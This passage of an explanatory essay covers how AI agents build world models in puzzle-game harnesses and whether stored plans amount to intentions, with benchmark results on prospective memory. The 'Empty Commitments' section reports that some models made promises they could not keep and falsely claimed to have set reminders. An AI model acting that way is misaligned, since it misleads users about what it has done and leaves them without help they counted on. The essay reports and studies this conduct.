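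With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games and completed 20 of them. Without the counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. In two games, the agent without counts kept repeating similar moves without testing an interaction it needed.

The notes helped as well. Without them, the agent needed more moves and tokens early in learning, although Courtis and colleagues tested this on only one game. Unlike a program, which has to commit to a rule, a note can record that colour may matter before anyone knows how. Their comparison did not include much stronger models, so it is unclear how much such a model would gain from the counts or the notes.

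### Models that write their own

GPT-6 Astra produced world models without being specifically asked to. In the Standard harness, it kept notes in its own shorthand. In one game, the line "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" recorded where to click to shorten one mechanism and turn another. The notes also described how objects interacted. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

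ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gave Astra a sandbox for running code. Astra built parsers, simulators, search programs and planners for each game. In TU93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra had recreated much of Rodionov's design without being told to.

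Astra didn't need these programs to solve the games. It scored close to 100% in the Provider Adapter harness, which adds no sandbox. The games were unpublished, so this is better evidence than Rodionov's results that a strong model can manage without an executable simulator. ARC Prize didn't test how much the shorthand contributed.

Han, Hu and colleagues also reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, using images and notes but no simulator. Their instructions encourage the model to build a compact description of the game in its notes, so it still keeps a written world model. NVIDIA claims the same score with the same model for AVO, its general coding agent, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. AVO received no special layer for building world models, but it can write code and may have made simulators anyway. NVIDIA warns that its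 comparison with other systems isn't a controlled test.

None of these results shows that an agent can do without a world model. To finish an unfamiliar level in fewer moves than most people, an agent has to predict what its moves will do, unless it remembers a solution from training. The most successful systems could all keep text as notes, code or retained reasoning, so it remains untested whether activations alone could hold the rules of a game over hundreds of moves. The strongest models have shown only that they can solve small, fully predictable games without having to write the rules as a program.

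### Demanding a model, or offering to check one

Rodionov's autumn study comes closest to testing whether the harness has to ask for a world model. All four agents ran on Codex, and most of the scores are averages of three runs through the public games:

| Agent | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high | Sol, extra high | Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No required world model | 27.6% | 50.5% | 70.8% | 89.6% |
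| The same, told to stop and report difficulties | 34.9% | 52.4% | 77.3% | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script that restarts failed levels | 45.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% | 93.3% |
| Text version, with a required written model | 53.2% | 71.1% | 92.2% | 97.9% |

The text version did best throughout. Its lead over the agent that only had to report difficulties shrank from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 7 with Sol at max effort. But the text version also sorted its records by level and attempt and followed more structured prompts. The script that restarts failed levels, which has nothing to do with world models, closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap on its own. Higher scores also came with more token use in every column, so some of the gain may come from extra thinking.

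A harness can also let the agent decide whether to write a simulator, and still check any simulator it writes. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the agent can submit up to 100 moves at once, with or without its own simulator. If it supplies one, the harness compares the simulator's predictions with each new frame as the moves are played. With this setup, a model like Astra, which writes simulators unprompted, would get the check during play that mattered most in Schema, and a model that does well with notes wouldn't have to maintain a simulator.

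## Does a stored plan amount to an intention?

Someone watching a coding agent with a task list may say that the agent intends to run the tests next. Philosophers disagree about whether this could be literally true. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the best-known account of what an intention requires, treats intentions as parts of plans.

### A seat on the 9:12

Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her to a meeting in Leeds on Thursday. The agent compares trains and coaches and books the 9:12 train. If it now intends to put her on that train, then on Bratman's account it has more than a preference, because the intention settles the choice between train and coach and lets the agent plan around the train. The plan is still partial, and the agent has to work out later how she will get to the station. The intention also limits what the agent will consider. If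 a dentist offers her 9:30 on Thursday, the agent should turn it down without weighing the appointment against the meeting. It should reconsider the train if there is a rail strike, but not if it finds a slightly cheaper coach.

*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) summarises the view that plans are partial commitments that save an agent from deciding everything afresh at every moment. Plans also let other people rely on the agent. Ben can finish his errands by deciding again at every door, but nobody could rely on meeting him at the library at three.

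Whether a stored plan amounts to an intention depends on whether it changes the agent's later choices. Suppose an agent has bought a train ticket and is then offered a 9:30 dentist appointment that conflicts with the trip. The ticket itself isn't the intention, because it would stay valid even if the agent accepted the appointment. An experimenter could offer the appointment to two copies of the agent, one with the train in its notes and one without. If both accept, the note is only text that had no effect on the choice.

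### Four philosophical positions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models have robust internal representations of the world, which carry information, affect behaviour and meet the other main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. One of their examples is a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and they consider it an open question whether language models have these. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

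On this view, a model that reads "9:12 to Leeds" in its notes may represent the train without having any settled tendency to turn down plans that conflict with it. Varying how the dentist words the offer would help to show whether the model has that tendency. An agent that declines "9:30 on Thursday" but accepts "a quick check-up after breakfast" doesn't have the stable disposition that an intention requires.

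According to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, Williams asks a narrower question in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", namely whether models have internal representations that resemble intentions, as distinct from beliefs, and his criteria include planning and a directive function. An intention to catch the 9:12 has a directive function because it should make the traveller's movements match the plan, whereas a belief about the 9:12 should match the timetable. The "rabbit" features in Claude's couplet seem to have a directive function, since suppressing them changed the line. But they are weak evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense, because they guided only a few words and the experiment didn't test whether the model would stick with "rabbit" if a better ending became available.

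Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that agents built on language models are normal agents. They argue that an agent must stay identifiable, continuous and consistent over time, and must keep its identity from one session to the next. A language model stores nothing between calls, its output varies, and small changes in wording can change what it does. They think adding a file of notes doesn't solve this, because "memory is just another form of context" and later output can depart from the notes.

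The last point is a prediction about behaviour that often fails in simple cases, such as Shkolnikov's tests with a written choice. It is also unclear why the model alone should count as the agent, since the model and its notes together do keep a state. Perrier and Bennett reply that such a combination has no clear boundaries, because two agents can share a model and part of a memory store. If both read the entry about the train, it is hard to say which of them has the plan.

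A fourth proposal compares written reasoning to inner speech. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests that a language model could play the part of inner speech within a larger system that also has memory, imagination and control over its attention. He draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children talk to themselves partly to guide their own actions. For example, a child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the order of the steps.

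A chain of thought can guide a model in a similar way, as He and colleagues' tests with filler showed. But a child who stops reciting still has a memory and a reason to finish tying her shoes. Buckner thinks a language model on its own lacks the faculties that keep long plans stable. On his account, written reasoning could help an agent form and follow an intention, but other parts of the system would have to maintain it.

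### Remembering to act later

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test of it for language models. The test simulates a week in 80 steps. At each step, the model picks an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of 81 earlier tasks is now due. Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event, such as a free appointment appearing in an online portal. The clock, email and nine other sources stay hidden unless the model checks them. The week also includes cancelled and rescheduled tasks, and 74 decoys.

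The score has to penalise both forgetting and acting at the wrong moment. If *TP* is the number of due actions the model takes, *FP* the number it takes when they aren't due, and *FN* the number it misses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A model that carries out two of three due tasks and adds one that isn't due scores 4/6, or 67%. Liu and Gabriel ran eight models through the same week with several kinds of help:

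| Help given to the model | Average F1 | Tasks from an earlier day completed | Rescheduled or altered tasks completed | Actions that weren't due, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
| To-do list carried from step to step | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
| Reminders to check, which the model can switch on | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |
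| Three assistant agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 65.1% to GPT-5.4, but that figure is the average of all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with optional reminders.

The to-do list is a stored plan, and it limited what the models did, cutting wrong actions by a third. It helped less with completing tasks. Across eight models, success on tasks from an earlier day fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, but this may be chance, because there were only seven such tasks and the drop amounts to four fewer successes in 56 attempts. The list also lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large, the two models that had done best without help. We can't tell from these totals whether a model left a task off its list or listed it and then skipped it.

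Models did worst when they had to look for the cue themselves. On tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock, no setup scored above 16.7%. On Bratman's account, an agent with an intention needs further plans for carrying it out. An agent that intends to book the first free appointment, for example, also needs a plan to keep checking the portal, and these models rarely acted as if they had one.

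*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests remembering a fact separately from acting on it. In one scenario, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the boot of a taxi. Much later, the user writes "I've arrived", and the assistant should mention the cello. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about such facts, it answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even after 100,000 tokens of conversation. But it mentioned them unprompted in over 90% of cases in the shortest conversations and under 40% in the longest.

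The model had never agreed to do anything about the cello, so these failures need not be broken intentions. A variant in which the user asks for a warning is a better test. On tasks about tracking the state of things, this request raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 gave the warning from 57.4% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it raised the rate from 31.5% to 80.6%, but the rate fell to 40.7% when the user's final message also contained an unrelated request.

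Some models had the opposite problem and gave warnings that were no longer needed. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, spoke up in 98.2% of the plain cases, but it correctly stayed silent only 43.9% of the time when the danger had already passed. In the train example, this would mean warning the woman after she had cancelled the trip. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any in these two studies, so the rates may be out of date.

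### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run tomorrow unless the user writes again. Tang, Shen and colleagues call this an empty commitment (*Empty Commitments*, 2026). Unlike a forgotten task, it fails when the model makes it, so the researchers could detect it by comparing a single reply with the agent's tools.

They wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across sessions. Each model answered them in five setups: with no tools, with basic tools such as a calculator, and with the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a long-term memory or a way to contact human staff. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed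 to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, usually said what it couldn't do, and failed in only 4.4% of its replies. It also judged all the replies, including its own. Two people labelled a sample and found that the judge had counted some honest refusals and clarifying questions as empty promises. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the open models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

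A scheduler reduced the open models' failures to 14.8%, but having the tool didn't guarantee that they would use it. Leaving aside replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, they made 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call without making the call. The researchers also tried three remedies. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Requests wrongly refused, with a scheduler |
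|---|---|---|---|
| Describe when the agent runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to call the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The rewriting worked by removing promises. It never added a missing call to the scheduler, so someone who needs a reminder still has to set an alarm herself, though an honest refusal is better for her than an empty promise.

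A scheduler can also carry out a plan after the reason for it has gone. Yang describes an assistant that prepares a good-luck message for the morning of a user's interview. The user then says the interview is cancelled, but a simple timer sends the message anyway. Yang's framework keeps future messages in a queue that the model can revise, and it checks each message against the latest conversation before sending it. The queue can also hold a time for the model to think again, without a message written in advance. Bratman's account allows this kind of check, provided the agent doesn't reopen the whole decision every time.

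### Facts and the word "intention"

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments can establish whether a note about the train makes an agent decline the dentist appointment, how often it does so, and whether the result holds after rewording or a long conversation. They can also test for an internal state that directs action beyond the next line. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets a suitable standard for such a state, requiring that it carry the relevant information and that the system use it.

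Other disagreements are about what to call the result. Millière and Buckner warn that researchers who use psychological terms differently may talk past one another, and "intention" is one such term. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses it for a model's whole internal state before it writes any token. By that definition, a model has an intention before every reply, including one that ignores the train. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter method, which lists the functions of beliefs, desires and intentions and checks which list an internal state fits. The answer then depends on which functions are listed for intentions. Claude's "rabbit" features qualify if directing the next few words is enough, but the couplet experiments don't show an intention if it must also resist reconsideration.

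| Question | Facts or the word? |
|---|---|
| Does the note about the train change later choices? | Facts |
| Will the agent run again before the train leaves? | Facts |
| Do the model's activations hold a commitment that lasts beyond a line? | Facts, once researchers agree on what counts as a commitment |
| Can an intention be partly in a file that a program has to load? | Mostly the word |
| Does an intention require one agent that persists over time? | Mostly the word |

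Perrier and Bennett make a factual claim and a conceptual one. The factual claim is that agents drift from their records, which may be true for some models, harnesses and tasks but not others. The conceptual claim is that a system held together by its harness isn't a normal agent, and this could be true even if the drift stopped. Suppose the agent protects the 9:12 in every trial unless there is a strike. A philosopher who attributes intentions wherever they best explain behaviour could say that it intended to get the woman to Leeds. Perrier and Bennett could accept the result of every trial and still disagree, because the agent's continuity would depend on a program reloading its notes.
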